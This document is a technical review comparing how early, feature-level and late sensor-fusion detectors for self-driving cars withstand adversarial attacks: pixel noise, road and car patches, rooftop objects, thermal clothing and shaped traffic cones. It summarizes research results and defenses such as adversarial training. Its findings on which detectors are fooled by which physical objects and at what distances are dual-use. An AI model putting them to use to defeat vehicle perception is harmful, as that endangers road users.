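The attacks used projected gradient descent, which changes the input in many small steps along the gradient and limits the total change to the permitted size after each step. They maximized the error in the position and size of the predicted boxes. For each sensor, one attack covered the whole input and another covered only the cars' bounding boxes. The lidar attacks moved points in 3D space, and the software then recomputed the depth map. In a black-box variant, the researchers computed the changes on one network and applied them to another.

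Input-level fusion did substantially better than the other fusion design under the full-image attack, but the two performed almost the same under the car-box attack and both lidar attacks. Both generally held up better than the single-sensor networks. Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box attacks on the image, but the two kinds were equally ineffective on the lidar.

The KITTI results were similar, except that input-level fusion was almost immune to lidar attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that this network used the lidar even less than its Waymo counterpart did. If so, its robustness to these attacks is of little value, because they changed data that the network barely used.

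The depth map also partly weakens lidar attacks, because projecting the points into the image and interpolating between them smooths out small shifts. AVOD uses a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, which preserves every shift, and the team found its lidar input even more vulnerable than its camera input. When they later trained AVOD against lidar attacks, they limited each shift to 0.15 meters instead of the 0.3 meters they used for YOLOv4. The weakness of the lidar attacks on YOLOv4 should therefore not be taken as evidence that lidar is hard to attack in BEV fusion.

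### What could have reversed the answer

Nearly everything about the experiment changed between the two versions.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Network | YOLOv3 detector; VGG and ResNet classifiers | YOLOv4 detector |
| Feature connections in the late design | Shortcut connections carry camera features only | Camera and lidar each have a full feature extractor, joined before the shared head |
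| Attack objective and score | Defeat recognition of one car ahead; success rate | Increase box error throughout the scene; mAP |
| Region the attacker can change | A sticker on the car | The whole image, or everything inside the cars' boxes |
| Data | KITTI, 66 cases | Waymo, 202 images; KITTI, 118 images |
| Training | For KITTI | From random weights on Waymo; KITTI networks start from the Waymo weights |

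The results most plausibly differ because the attacks change the image in different ways. The full-image attack of 2022 makes small, capped pixel changes, which a separate image backbone can amplify before fusion, so input-level fusion would be less vulnerable to it. A sticker has no such cap on its contrast, and an input-level network mixes it with the lidar data from the first layer on. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by running the sticker attack on the YOLOv4 pair or the full-image attack on the YOLOv3 pair.

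In the 2022 version, the car-box attack is the most similar to the sticker attack, and the two designs nearly tied against it. The evidence for a true reversal is therefore weaker than the two conclusions suggest. Late feature fusion no longer had a clear advantage against attacks confined to cars, but input-level fusion was clearly better only when the attacker could alter the whole image, which someone with a printed pattern cannot do.

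The attack objective may also matter. A car directly ahead returns many lidar points, so a separate lidar branch gives the network good evidence, which the sticker leaves mostly intact. The 2022 score averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists at all distances, including objects with so few lidar points that a clean lidar branch is of little use.

The shortcut connections are a less likely explanation. They gave camera features another route to the output of the 2020 late design, which should have made it more vulnerable to camera attacks, but it was the more robust of the two. Removing them should, if anything, have made late feature fusion more robust in 2022.

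Training could have shifted the result in either direction. The researchers trained the Waymo networks from random weights because they worried that networks pretrained on ordinary images would rely too much on the camera and too little on the lidar. Two equally accurate networks can depend on different sensors, as in Kim and Ghosh's linear model, and that dependence may change with the training data.

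Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, measured how much networks depend on the color and near-infrared channels of satellite images. They replaced the near-infrared channel of each image with that of another image chosen at random and recorded the relative loss of accuracy, then did the same for color. In networks that classify aircraft, the input-level design depended more on color and the late feature design more on near-infrared, although all the networks trained for this task scored between 91.8% and 92.5%. A simple explanation is that color fills three of the four input channels in the input-level design but only half of the features that reach the final layers in the late feature design.

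The explanation failed on the next task, in which the networks had to label every pixel of a city scene. Both designs depended mainly on color, and late feature fusion did so more strongly. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one network per design for this task, so the difference could partly be chance. Still, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found a matching pattern in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* when they added simulated snow, which is weaker in near-infrared. Compared with clean images, overlap with the correct labels fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for input-level fusion and from 0.76 to 0.50 for late feature fusion.

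The same mechanism could make either fusion design look better in a camera–lidar test, depending on which sensor the attacker chooses. But it can't fully explain the 2022 results, because the input-level network on KITTI seemed to depend heavily on the camera, which should have made it weak against camera attacks.

The changed conclusion has also caused confusion in later citations. Bishoff and colleagues cite the project as finding that late fusion is more robust, but they give the title of the published version, which reports the opposite. Anyone citing the project as evidence has to state which version they mean.

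### Adversarial training narrows the gap

Adversarial training shows a network attacked examples during training so that it learns to answer them correctly. In the notation used earlier for attacks, it looks for the parameters

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2} L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1 m_1,\; x_2+\delta_2 m_2;\; \theta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the result. Running a many-step attack on every training image would take too long, so the researchers used a single large step from a random starting point and saved the stronger many-step attack for testing. They trained separate networks against camera attacks, lidar attacks and both together.

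After training against camera attacks, the two fusion designs performed about equally well under those attacks, largely because the input-level network, which had been the better one, got worse. Training with full-image attacks made it less robust than before, except at attack strengths where every network failed badly. Late feature fusion improved, but only against full-image attacks.

Full-image training also reduced accuracy on clean data, cutting the input-level network's score on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200. Wang, Wu and colleagues show a late-fusion network that, after the same training, draws an enormous box around a car. A vehicle that plans its path around such a box could hardly move. The drop was smaller on KITTI, from 0.478 to 0.411 for input-level fusion and from 0.450 to 0.403 for late feature fusion.

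Training with attacks inside the cars' bounding boxes did less harm. On KITTI it left the input-level network at 0.441 and the late-fusion network at 0.422. It also worked nearly as well as full-image training against full-image attacks, and much better against attacks inside the boxes. The team interprets this to mean that a network can overfit to an unrealistically powerful attacker and become too cautious.

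Training against attacks on one sensor also usually made networks more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Networks trained against full-image camera attacks became much worse at handling lidar attacks, and late feature fusion usually suffered more than input-level fusion. Training against lidar attacks usually reduced robustness to camera attacks too, but by less. The exception was a late-fusion network trained with lidar attacks inside the cars' bounding boxes, which lost no robustness to camera attacks.

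A likely reason is that the network learns to rely less on the sensor attacked during training and more on the clean one. This is sensible if the attacker always chooses the same sensor. If the attacker switches to the other one, the extra reliance becomes a weakness, as it does when weight is moved from one sensor to the other in Kim and Ghosh's linear model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested training against attacks on both sensors at once, which should remove this problem. Input-level fusion became slightly more robust than the original network to full-image and full-lidar attacks. Late feature fusion remained less robust than its original network to camera attacks. Both designs became less robust to lidar attacks inside the cars' boxes. Joint training again worked best when the training attacks were confined to those boxes, even when the test attack covered the entire input.

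The success of joint training may depend on the fusion layer. Kim and Ghosh found that training AVOD with noise in both sensors at once made it robust to noise in either sensor when it used their channel-mixing layer. When it averaged the features instead, it had to be trained with one noisy sensor at a time to gain the same robustness. These experiments used random noise, so they do not contradict the weaker results against optimized attacks.

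A test outside driving was also discouraging. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) applied the adversarial training of Wang, Wu and colleagues to a network that recognizes objects from color and depth. The training improved robustness to patches only slightly, and less than a separate detector of manipulated inputs did.

### No independent detectors in either version

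Both versions of the project implement late fusion by joining camera and lidar features inside one network, which leaves no intact list of lidar detections to fall back on when the camera features are wrong. Neither version tests strict late fusion, in which a rule merges the outputs of two separate detectors, so the results cannot show whether that design would do better.

The 2022 experiment included the networks needed for such a test. The camera-only and lidar-only networks are complete detectors, and merging their boxes would have produced a third fusion design with the same basic architecture. Under a camera attack, accepting boxes from either detector would have kept every object the lidar network found, though false boxes from the camera network could still have reduced the mAP.

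Even then, the result might have made late fusion look less robust than it is. The lidar-only network scored 0.238 on Waymo because it had to recognize objects in an interpolated depth map, so a fused network could fall from 0.361 to 0.238 under attack and still match it. Modern 3D detectors get most of their accuracy from the lidar. The BEVFusion of Liang and colleagues, for example, loses only 0.03 on nuScenes without its camera stream, so an intact lidar detector would preserve far more of such a system's accuracy.

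### One attacked input among several

Matched comparisons in other fields mostly favor later fusion when the attacker controls a single input. Yang, Lin and colleagues ran one on short videos of human actions. Each network received two to five frames, and the attacker could change one of them. The early design placed the frames side by side in one large image, while the late design processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs. The table gives the percentage of videos the networks classified correctly.

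| Frames | Early, clean | Early, one frame attacked | Late, clean | Late, one frame attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7 | 16.3 | 72.4 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 22.5 | 73.5 | 67.0 |

Extra clean frames helped the late design much more than the early one, which barely benefited. Yang, Lin and colleagues explain that in the early design the attacked input affects how the network extracts features from the clean inputs, while the late design mostly prevents this by processing each input separately.

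Frames of one video are nearly copies of each other, so this is an unusually easy case for averaging. With less similar inputs, the advantage shrank or disappeared. In a test on kitchen videos with images, motion and sound, an attack on the images reduced verb accuracy from 59.0% to 0.1% with concatenated features, and from 56.8% to 0.3% with the averaged outputs of separately trained networks. Averaging still kept the correct verb among the top five guesses 58.1% of the time, against 25.0% for concatenation. So the clean inputs still had some influence, but rarely enough to make the correct verb the top guess. The performance of the averaged networks in the KITTI test collapsed in much the same way.

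A third comparison tested networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative from video, sound and text. Under an attack on the sound, a network that mixed the inputs early was right 15.9% of the time, and one that mixed them late was right 56.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even the late design had lost nearly all its useful accuracy. Under an attack on the text, its accuracy dropped to 39.1%.

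*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) compares early and late fusion on two images made from the same financial data, one of prices and trading volume and the other of technical indicators. With a small network, the stronger attack on the price image lowered the score from 0.107 to −0.101 for early fusion and from 0.100 to −0.048 for late fusion. With the larger ResNet18, attacks lowered both scores to about −1. The paper concludes that late fusion helps mainly when the attacker cannot manipulate both images, and offers no guarantee otherwise.

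The fusion point made little difference when the attacker tampered with the training data instead of the input. Bishoff and colleagues altered 10% of the training images so that a black line or square would later make the network label trees as buildings. The line succeeded on 93.2% of the relevant pixels with input-level fusion and 93.7% with late feature fusion, and the square on 93.2% and 92.8%. In a further test with a planted texture, the rates were 90.1% and 91.1%. This is to be expected, because both networks learn the attacker's rule during training and neither design counteracts it.

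### One attack on both a camera and a thermal sensor

The most complete comparison so far uses color and thermal cameras. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this pairing, tested only one feature-level network. The network kept 53% of its clean score when an attack changed the color image by at most 10 brightness steps, 55% when the same attack was applied to the thermal image, and 35% when both images were attacked. These results showed that the network was vulnerable through either sensor, but not whether a different fusion point would help.

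Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, compared three detectors from one family that combine the images at the input, in the features or at the prediction stage. The third merges detections by a probabilistic rule, which is close to decision-level fusion. They also included a pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera, with no merging. The attack uses clothing with printed colors that affect the visible image and patches of metal film that affect the thermal one. They had full access to each model and optimized a pattern against each system's final confidence score, so the attack was adaptive for the late design too.

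The table shows how often the detectors missed the person, in percent. It includes MAP (an older patch attack on both kinds of camera) and two standard optimization methods that the team tried in place of its own.

| Pattern | Early | Middle | Late | Visible detector | Thermal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, simulated | 15.6 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| MAP, simulated | 31.4 | 37.2 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
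| Gumbel-Softmax method, simulated | 78.6 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 22.6 |
| Straight-through method, simulated | 95.6 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Full method, simulated | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Ordinary clothes, real | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Full method, real | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

Late fusion looks much safer than the other two fused designs under the weaker attacks. The MAP results alone would suggest that it cuts the success rate to about a third. This advantage shrinks and then vanishes as the optimization improves. The weaker attacks seem to have measured how hard each design is to optimize against, which matters if attackers are unskilled but is a poor guide to how vulnerable the design is to a capable one. The same doubt applies to any comparison that uses a single attack of moderate strength, including the sticker tests of 2020.

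The real clothes, which five volunteers wore in 116 videos, worked slightly better against late fusion than against designs that fuse earlier. The differences are small, and the detectors already missed 15% to 20% of people in ordinary clothes. These results are too weak to show that late fusion is worse, but they give no sign that it is better when one object disrupts both sensors.

The two separate detectors did best in the real tests, but they belong to a newer family, so the fusion point is not the only difference. Zhu and colleagues report their misses separately. Under the either-detector rule, a system would fail only when both missed. The detectors missed in 61.2% and 64.4% of cases, so both must have missed in between 25.6% and 61.2% of cases. A merged pair could therefore have been far more robust than the late-fusion detector or only moderately so. In the simulation, the miss rates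 were 98.8% and 99.4%, so a merged pair would also have missed the person at least 98.2% of the time.

Clothes optimized against one fusion design did not always fool another. Those optimized against the early-fusion detector fooled the middle-fusion one 99.0% of the time but the late-fusion one only 11.2%. Clothes optimized against the late-fusion detector fooled the early-fusion one 92.8% of the time. However, the clothes made for the early-fusion detector also fooled a second late-fusion detector, from an older family, 96.2% of the time, so these results do not establish that late fusion generally hinders an attacker who does not know the fusion design.

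Attacks optimized against other detectors transferred worst to the separate YOLOv11 pair. Clothes optimized against any of the three fused detectors succeeded against the pair no more than 1.0% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues optimized one pattern against all four systems together, it succeeded against the pair 96.2% of the time and against each fused detector more than 99% of the time. An attacker who prepares for several fusion designs therefore doesn't need to know which one a vehicle uses.

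## The same camera or object attack on different published detectors

The matched experiments used fairly small networks that draw boxes in the camera image. For modern 3D detectors, most of the evidence comes from less controlled tests, in which researchers run the same attack on several published networks. These networks differ in image backbone, training and how they select candidate objects, as well as in how they fuse the sensors, so a difference in the results can have several causes.

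The tests also leave out late fusion, covering only feature-level networks, one point-decoration model and one cascade. Cheng and colleagues, who tested the widest range of designs, note that the open driving systems Apollo and Autoware.ai merge the outputs of separate detectors, and that no open driving system had yet adopted the networks they attacked.

### A patch on the road and a patch on the car

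Cheng and colleagues chose detectors that ranked near the top of the nuScenes leaderboard in 2022, so their results apply to that generation of networks. Two of the fusion models are named BEVFusion. They call Liu and colleagues' version BEVFusion-MIT and Liang and colleagues' version BEVFusion-PKU. The other fusion models are TransFusion, DeepInteraction, PointAugmenting and UVTR, a feature-level network that aligns the two sensors in a 3D grid. For comparison, they included BEVFormer, which builds an overhead feature map from camera images alone. The attacks are white-box and change only the camera images.

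In one test, the attacker laid a 2 by 2.5 meter patch on the road, 7 meters ahead of the vehicle. The scene was a single nuScenes recording in which the vehicle waits at a traffic light. The researchers optimized the patch on the first 245 frames to lower the scores of all detected objects, then measured mAP over seven classes on the remaining 245 frames.

The other test used a recording in which the vehicle follows a car. The patch was a 1-meter square covering about a ninth of that car's rear, and the optimization lowered only that car's score. The table gives the values without and with each patch.

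| Detector | Fusion design | mAP, patch on road | Score of the car, patch on car |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | BEV fusion | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 (−76%) |
| BEVFusion-MIT | BEV fusion | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 (−69%) |
| TransFusion | Feature-level, attention | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 (−89%) |
| DeepInteraction | Feature-level, attention | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 (−83%) |
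| UVTR | Feature-level, 3D grid | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 (−79%) |
| PointAugmenting | Point decoration | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 (−76%) |
| BEVFormer | Camera only | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 (−90%) |

The road patch severely reduced detection performance in the two BEV fusion models and had almost no effect on the other five. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.99 to 0.24 in BEVFusion-PKU and to 0.34 in BEVFusion-MIT.

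These losses are far larger than the camera's contribution to either model. On the full nuScenes validation set, adding camera data to lidar raises BEVFusion-PKU's score by 0.03 and BEVFusion-MIT's by 0.088. The road patch lowered their scores by 0.471 and 0.333. Scores from one recording are not directly comparable with scores from the full set, but a gap this wide means that the corrupted image features interfered with the networks' use of good lidar data.

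The patch on the car nearly reverses the order. Among the fusion models, the car's score fell most in TransFusion, which the road patch had not affected, and least in BEVFusion-MIT. The score also collapsed in PointAugmenting, even though the attack can change only the image features attached to each lidar point there, and the points still traced the car's shape.

All seven averages ended below 0.3, the score that Cheng and colleagues required for a valid detection. Because they are averages over frames, they do not show how often the car went undetected. The test used one car in one recording, so the difference between a 69% loss and an 89% loss may not hold elsewhere. The finding that the attack worked on all six fusion models is better supported. The mAP for other objects in the scene changed by at most 0.34%, so this patch acts locally even in the BEV fusion models.

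The road patch barely affected BEVFormer, which uses no lidar, so lidar may not be what protected TransFusion and the others. BEVFormer also detects objects on an overhead grid, so the grid alone does not make a detector vulnerable to a patch on the road.

Distance limits both attacks. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 meters, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% to 71% when it lay 7 to 9 meters away, by 9% at 9.5 meters and by almost nothing at 10. In a driving simulator, at 15 meters, a 1-meter square on a car cut the car's detection score in DeepInteraction from 0.655 to 0.146, but a half-meter square cut it only to 0.626.

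Cheng and colleagues also printed a road patch and photographed it with three volunteers standing in the positions of pedestrians from a nuScenes recording. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 frames with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The lidar data still came from the original recording, so the experiment shows that the patch works after being printed and photographed, but not that it would work against a complete vehicle.

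### Mapping the vulnerable parts of the image

Trying out a patch at every position in an image would take far too long, so Cheng and colleagues use optimization to find the vulnerable areas. The method adjusts a pattern *p* as large as the whole image, together with a mask *M* whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each part of it. If *s* stands for the scores of the detected objects, *x*₁ for the image and *x*₂ for the lidar data, the method solves

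$$\min_{p,\,M}\; \operatorname{mean}\big(s(x_1',x_2)^2\big)+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}(M^2), \qquad x_1' = x_1\odot(1-M)+p\odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ balances the two terms. Lower object scores reduce the first term, and a fainter mask reduces the second. The mask therefore keeps high values only where the pattern does enough damage to outweigh the penalty, and a picture of the mask serves as a sensitivity map. One map takes about 1.2 hours to compute.

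The researchers call a detector object-sensitive if, across ten scenes, the mask is on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. Both BEVFusion models were globally sensitive. The other four fusion models and BEVFormer were object-sensitive, which matches the road patch results.

They also checked the maps against ordinary 50-by-50-pixel patches in one scene. A patch on the road had a negligible effect on DeepInteraction, while one over pedestrians hid mainly those pedestrians. In BEVFusion-PKU, a patch in either place also hid objects around it.

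### The image backbone as an alternative explanation

The two globally sensitive detectors are the two BEV fusion designs, so the overhead grid is an obvious possible cause. But they also share an image backbone, Swin, whereas TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use versions of ResNet. ResNet is built from small filters, usually 3 by 3 pixels, and responds mostly to local detail. Swin is a transformer, a network built from attention layers, and combines information from more distant parts of the image. With Swin, a patch on the road can therefore change the features of a pedestrian several meters away before any fusion.

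To separate the two explanations, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 in place of Swin and recomputed its sensitivity map. The vulnerable areas now concentrated on objects, even though the model still fused its sensors on an overhead grid. They conclude that the backbone has a significant effect and recommend ResNet50 as the safer choice.

This is the most informative check in the study because it changes one component and keeps the fusion design fixed. It is incomplete, though, because the team reports only the new map and did not repeat the road-patch attack on the retrained model or put Swin into TransFusion to see whether its vulnerable areas would spread. The best reading for now is that much of BEV fusion's apparent weakness may come from the backbone. The backbone affects how far the damage spreads across the image, while the fusion step still determines whether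 clean lidar data can compensate.

Work on ordinary image faults supports the idea that the backbone matters by itself. *RoboBEV* (2023) tested camera-only detectors under simulated fog, snow, blur and lighting changes. BEVDet was much more vulnerable to bright and dark images with a Swin backbone than with a ResNet one. PolarFormer and SRCN3D each had similar clean accuracy with either of two backbones, but their ResNet versions were more robust to most faults. None of these faults were adversarial, so the results show only that changing the backbone can alter robustness to such faults.

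When detectors share a backbone, the effect of the overhead grid depends on the attacker's aim. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) compared four camera-only detectors with a ResNet101 backbone, two with an overhead grid and two without. The grid gave no clear advantage against attacks that only maximized error. But against attacks on the position of the boxes, BEVDepth, which uses the grid, scored about 53% higher than PGD-Det, which has none.

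A detector that resists a patch on the road can still be vulnerable to other attacks from beside the target. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) designed a textured 3D object that stands next to a vehicle without touching it, and used the same object in every scene. They optimized it to disturb both the overhead features and the final boxes of camera-only BEV detectors. It degraded the detection of real vehicles in several such detectors, from various angles and distances. Li and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' reliance on context, meaning which things usually appear near each other. BEVFormer's resistance to one flat patch therefore does not show that detectors of its kind rely only on the pixels on an object.

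### Pixel noise and patches on every object

BEVFusion-MIT also did worse than TransFusion in a test on the full nuScenes validation set. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked seven detectors in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*. Five use only cameras, while these two also use lidar and are both feature-level designs. The table shows the mAP of the two fusion models when the attacker changes only the images. Patch sizes are shares of each object's 2D box.

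| Attack on the images | TransFusion | BEVFusion-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.685 |
| Noise of at most 1 brightness step out of 255 | 0.487 | 0.307 |
| Noise of at most 2 steps | 0.362 | 0.191 |
| Noise of at most 8 steps | 0.283 | 0.075 |
| New patch for every object in every frame, 10% | 0.465 | 0.291 |
| One patch per object, unchanged through a scene, 10% | 0.589 | 0.491 |
| One patch per object class, 10% | 0.650 | 0.614 |

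The fusion models did much better than the camera-only detectors, all of which fell to 0.012 or less under the strongest noise, but they did badly compared with lidar alone. Cheng and colleagues list lidar-only scores of 0.655 for TransFusion and 0.576 for BEVFusion-MIT. Noise of a single brightness step, which no human would notice, pushed both fused models well below those scores, so they would have detected more without their cameras.

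Like pixel noise, a new patch for every frame requires access to the data inside the vehicle. A patch that stays fixed to its object throughout a scene is easier to use but did less damage. A single pattern for all cars, or for all pedestrians, is easier still but had little effect on either fusion model. BEVFusion-MIT scored lower than the other fusion model under every attack, but the gap shrank from 0.18 under one-step noise to 0.036 with one patch per class.

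This seems to contradict the result for the patch on the car, which hurt TransFusion more. That test altered a single car and measured its score, whereas Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put patches on all objects at once and measured accuracy across the whole scene, including false detections. In a globally sensitive detector, each patch may also harm the detection of neighboring objects. That would explain why BEVFusion-MIT does relatively badly when every object has a patch, but neither team tested this.

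Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the networks pick candidate objects. BEVFusion-MIT picks them from the fused overhead map, so corrupted image features influence the search from the start. They describe TransFusion as starting from lidar features and bringing in the images later. But the published versions of the two models also differ in backbone, and only BEVFusion-MIT was trained on randomly resized, rotated and flipped images, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

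When the attacker moved only lidar points, the order reversed and BEVFusion-MIT was the more robust of the two. When the attacker altered both inputs, BEVFusion-MIT again tended to be more vulnerable. This is the same trade-off as in Kim and Ghosh's linear model.

To test the effect of the overhead grid more cleanly, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a camera-only detector without a grid. Both use ResNet101 and attention layers. Noise of one brightness step disturbed the two networks' image features almost equally, with a normalized error of 4.80 for BEVFormer and 4.75 for DETR3D, so any difference in robustness should arise after feature extraction. The attack raised activity in empty areas of BEVFormer's overhead map, and the detector reported many objects there. The researchers attribute this to the map covering the whole surroundings, which gives it many features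 that no real object needs and that an attacker can exploit.

The explanation is plausible, but the difference it has to explain varies with the attack. A noise attack computed in one pass left DETR3D at 0.104 and BEVFormer at 0.063. After ten passes, both were close to zero, at 0.018 and 0.016. With one patch per object class, covering 5% of each object, BEVFormer did better, at 0.198 against DETR3D's 0.155. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues credit BEVFormer's memory of earlier frames, which makes it harder to find one pattern that works every time. Giving BEVDet a similar memory also raised its score under the patch attack.

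There is some evidence, at least in camera-only networks, that BEV detectors have a weakness that does not come from the backbone. None of these studies varied the grid in a fusion model while holding the backbone fixed.

### Objects that both sensors record

An object on the roof of a car changes the lidar data as well as the camera image, unlike a flat print. Researchers can optimize the object's shape and texture separately to measure how much each sensor contributes to the failure. Tu, Li and colleagues did this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) with MMF, a feature-level network that projects image features into 3D and combines them with lidar features. They added the object to recordings digitally and used one design for all vehicles in a dataset. The object could be up to about 1.6 meters across and 1 meter high.

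The table gives the share of detected vehicles that MMF stopped detecting once they carried the object, and the share of attempts that produced at least one false detection. The first row comes from an earlier attack on a lidar-only detector. XENITH is a set of recordings from North American cities with about 78,000 vehicles, compared with 12,000 in KITTI.

| Detector and object | Missed, KITTI | Missed, XENITH | False object, XENITH |
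|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only detector, optimized shape | 31.9% | 23.8% | 10.7% |
| MMF, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| MMF, optimized against lidar | 8.0% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| MMF, optimized against camera | 26.1% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| MMF, optimized against both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 11.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through lidar, but it also let the attacker target the image. On KITTI, the best attack on the fused detector, MMF, succeeded about as often as the attack on the lidar-only detector. On XENITH, the fused detector was clearly more vulnerable. Nearly all of the damage there came through the image, since attacking both sensors raised the share of missed vehicles by less than half a percentage point over attacking the image alone.

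Some of the false detections appeared far from the car with the object on its roof. MMF assigns image features to lidar points by projecting the points into the image, and a point on a distant wall can land on or next to the pixels that show the object. The wall point then receives the object's corrupted features, and if these are strong enough to outweigh the lidar features, MMF detects a car where there is none. Points that are far apart in space can be neighbors in the image, so an error of a few pixels is enough to cause this.

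Tu and colleagues give two reasons why such errors occur in practice. Each image feature summarizes a neighborhood of pixels, so the object can influence features beyond its own outline. The lidar also sweeps continuously while the camera takes its picture in an instant, so the vehicle has moved by the time the lidar reaches some points, and the projection is slightly out of date. Late fusion never attaches image features to lidar points, so false objects cannot arise this way.

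Adversarial training reduced missed vehicles much more than false objects. On XENITH, adversarial training with an added step that filters noise from the image features cut missed vehicles from 43.2% to 3.6%, but it cut false objects only from 11.8% to 7.5%. A random object already causes 4.2%. Accuracy on clean data dropped by less than one point. Tu and colleagues think the false objects persist partly because pixels are paired with the wrong points, which more training examples do not correct.

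*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) compares a cascade with a feature-level network, using a similar rooftop object. The cascade is Frustum PointNets, with YOLOv3 as its first-stage image detector. The feature-level network is EPNet, which adds image features to lidar points at several depths in the network. The table shows the percentage of detected cars in KITTI that each detector lost.

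| Object on the roof | Frustum PointNets | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gray sphere | 24.4 | 5.5 |
| Optimized against lidar | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| Optimized against camera | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Optimized against both | 55.6 | 63.2 |

The cascade detected cars less well when any object was on the roof. A gray sphere that was not designed to be adversarial lowered its average precision for easy cars from 91.2 to 52.8, while EPNet's fell only from 95.9 to 94.7. Abdelfattah and colleagues explain that the cascade's lidar stage trains on narrow frustums that contain little besides a car, so it never learns to handle cars carrying cargo.

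The study counts a car as detected only if the volume shared by the reported and true boxes is more than 70% of the total volume they cover. With a looser requirement, the cascade still found most of the cars, because it assumes that every frustum contains one. The lidar attack tends to produce a badly fitted box, which matters for braking distance but is less dangerous than no box.

An attack through the camera succeeded against both designs in a little under half of all cases. EPNet lost slightly more cars than the cascade, even though the cascade's lidar stage never processes a car that the image stage has missed and EPNet has no such restriction. The comparison was not quite even, because the object used against EPNet could be 120 centimeters long and wide, compared with 80 for the cascade, and a larger object covers more of the image. The researchers also optimized EPNet's object against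 the whole network at once, whereas for the cascade they fixed the shape first and then found a texture to fool the image stage. The figures support the claim that both designs are vulnerable through the camera, but they are not enough to rank the two.

In the lidar attacks, EPNet shows the same pattern as MMF. An earlier rooftop object hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN, a lidar-only detector of similar design, while the shape optimized against EPNet hid only 5.9%.

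### A traffic cone with a different weak sensor in each detector

In *AdvMTO*, however, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the camera is not always the weak point of a fusion model. They attacked BEVFusion-MIT, DeepInteraction and BEVFormer with a traffic cone placed 6.5 meters ahead of the vehicle, optimizing its color and shape to hide the cone itself. They started from the same cone but fitted a separate version to each detector, with full access to its parameters.

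The cone is a digital model made of about 16,000 small colored disks, from which the software generates both camera images and lidar points. Fusion detectors usually combine the current lidar sweep with several earlier ones, so Cui and colleagues recomputed the points for each sweep from the vehicle's position at that time. The test covers 181 placements in 86 nuScenes scenes. The three detectors recognized the unaltered cone at every placement.

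To isolate each sensor's effect, the researchers tested each fusion detector on camera images of the altered cone paired with lidar data of the normal one, and on the reverse. The table shows the cone's average score and, in brackets, the share of placements where the score fell below 0.3.

| Data from the altered cone | BEVFusion-MIT | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 (24%) | 0.049 (100%) |
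| Lidar only | 0.241 (64%) | 0.366 (28%) |
| Both | 0.180 (82%) | 0.017 (100%) |

DeepInteraction failed because of its camera input every time. BEVFusion-MIT was mostly unaffected by the altered colors and failed because of its lidar input. Both are feature-level networks, so the fusion category alone does not show which sensor is more vulnerable.

The result is consistent with the car-patch attack, in which DeepInteraction also lost more of the target's score than BEVFusion-MIT. It is harder to reconcile with the pixel-noise attack, which broke BEVFusion-MIT through the camera alone. The noise may have had more effect because it covers the entire image, whereas the altered colors cover only a small cone. Or the color attack on BEVFusion-MIT may have been weak, since Cui and colleagues used a different training objective for each detector and only 20 optimization steps. The thermal-clothing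 experiments showed how much a stronger optimizer can change such a comparison.

The shape attacks give a reason for caution, because the detector more vulnerable to one method was less vulnerable to the other. Cui and colleagues adapted an older method, first developed to defeat Apollo, that deforms the surface of an object. It hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of placements and from BEVFusion-MIT in 3%. Their own method, which moved the surface by at most 10 centimeters, succeeded in 34% of placements against DeepInteraction and 60% against BEVFusion-MIT.

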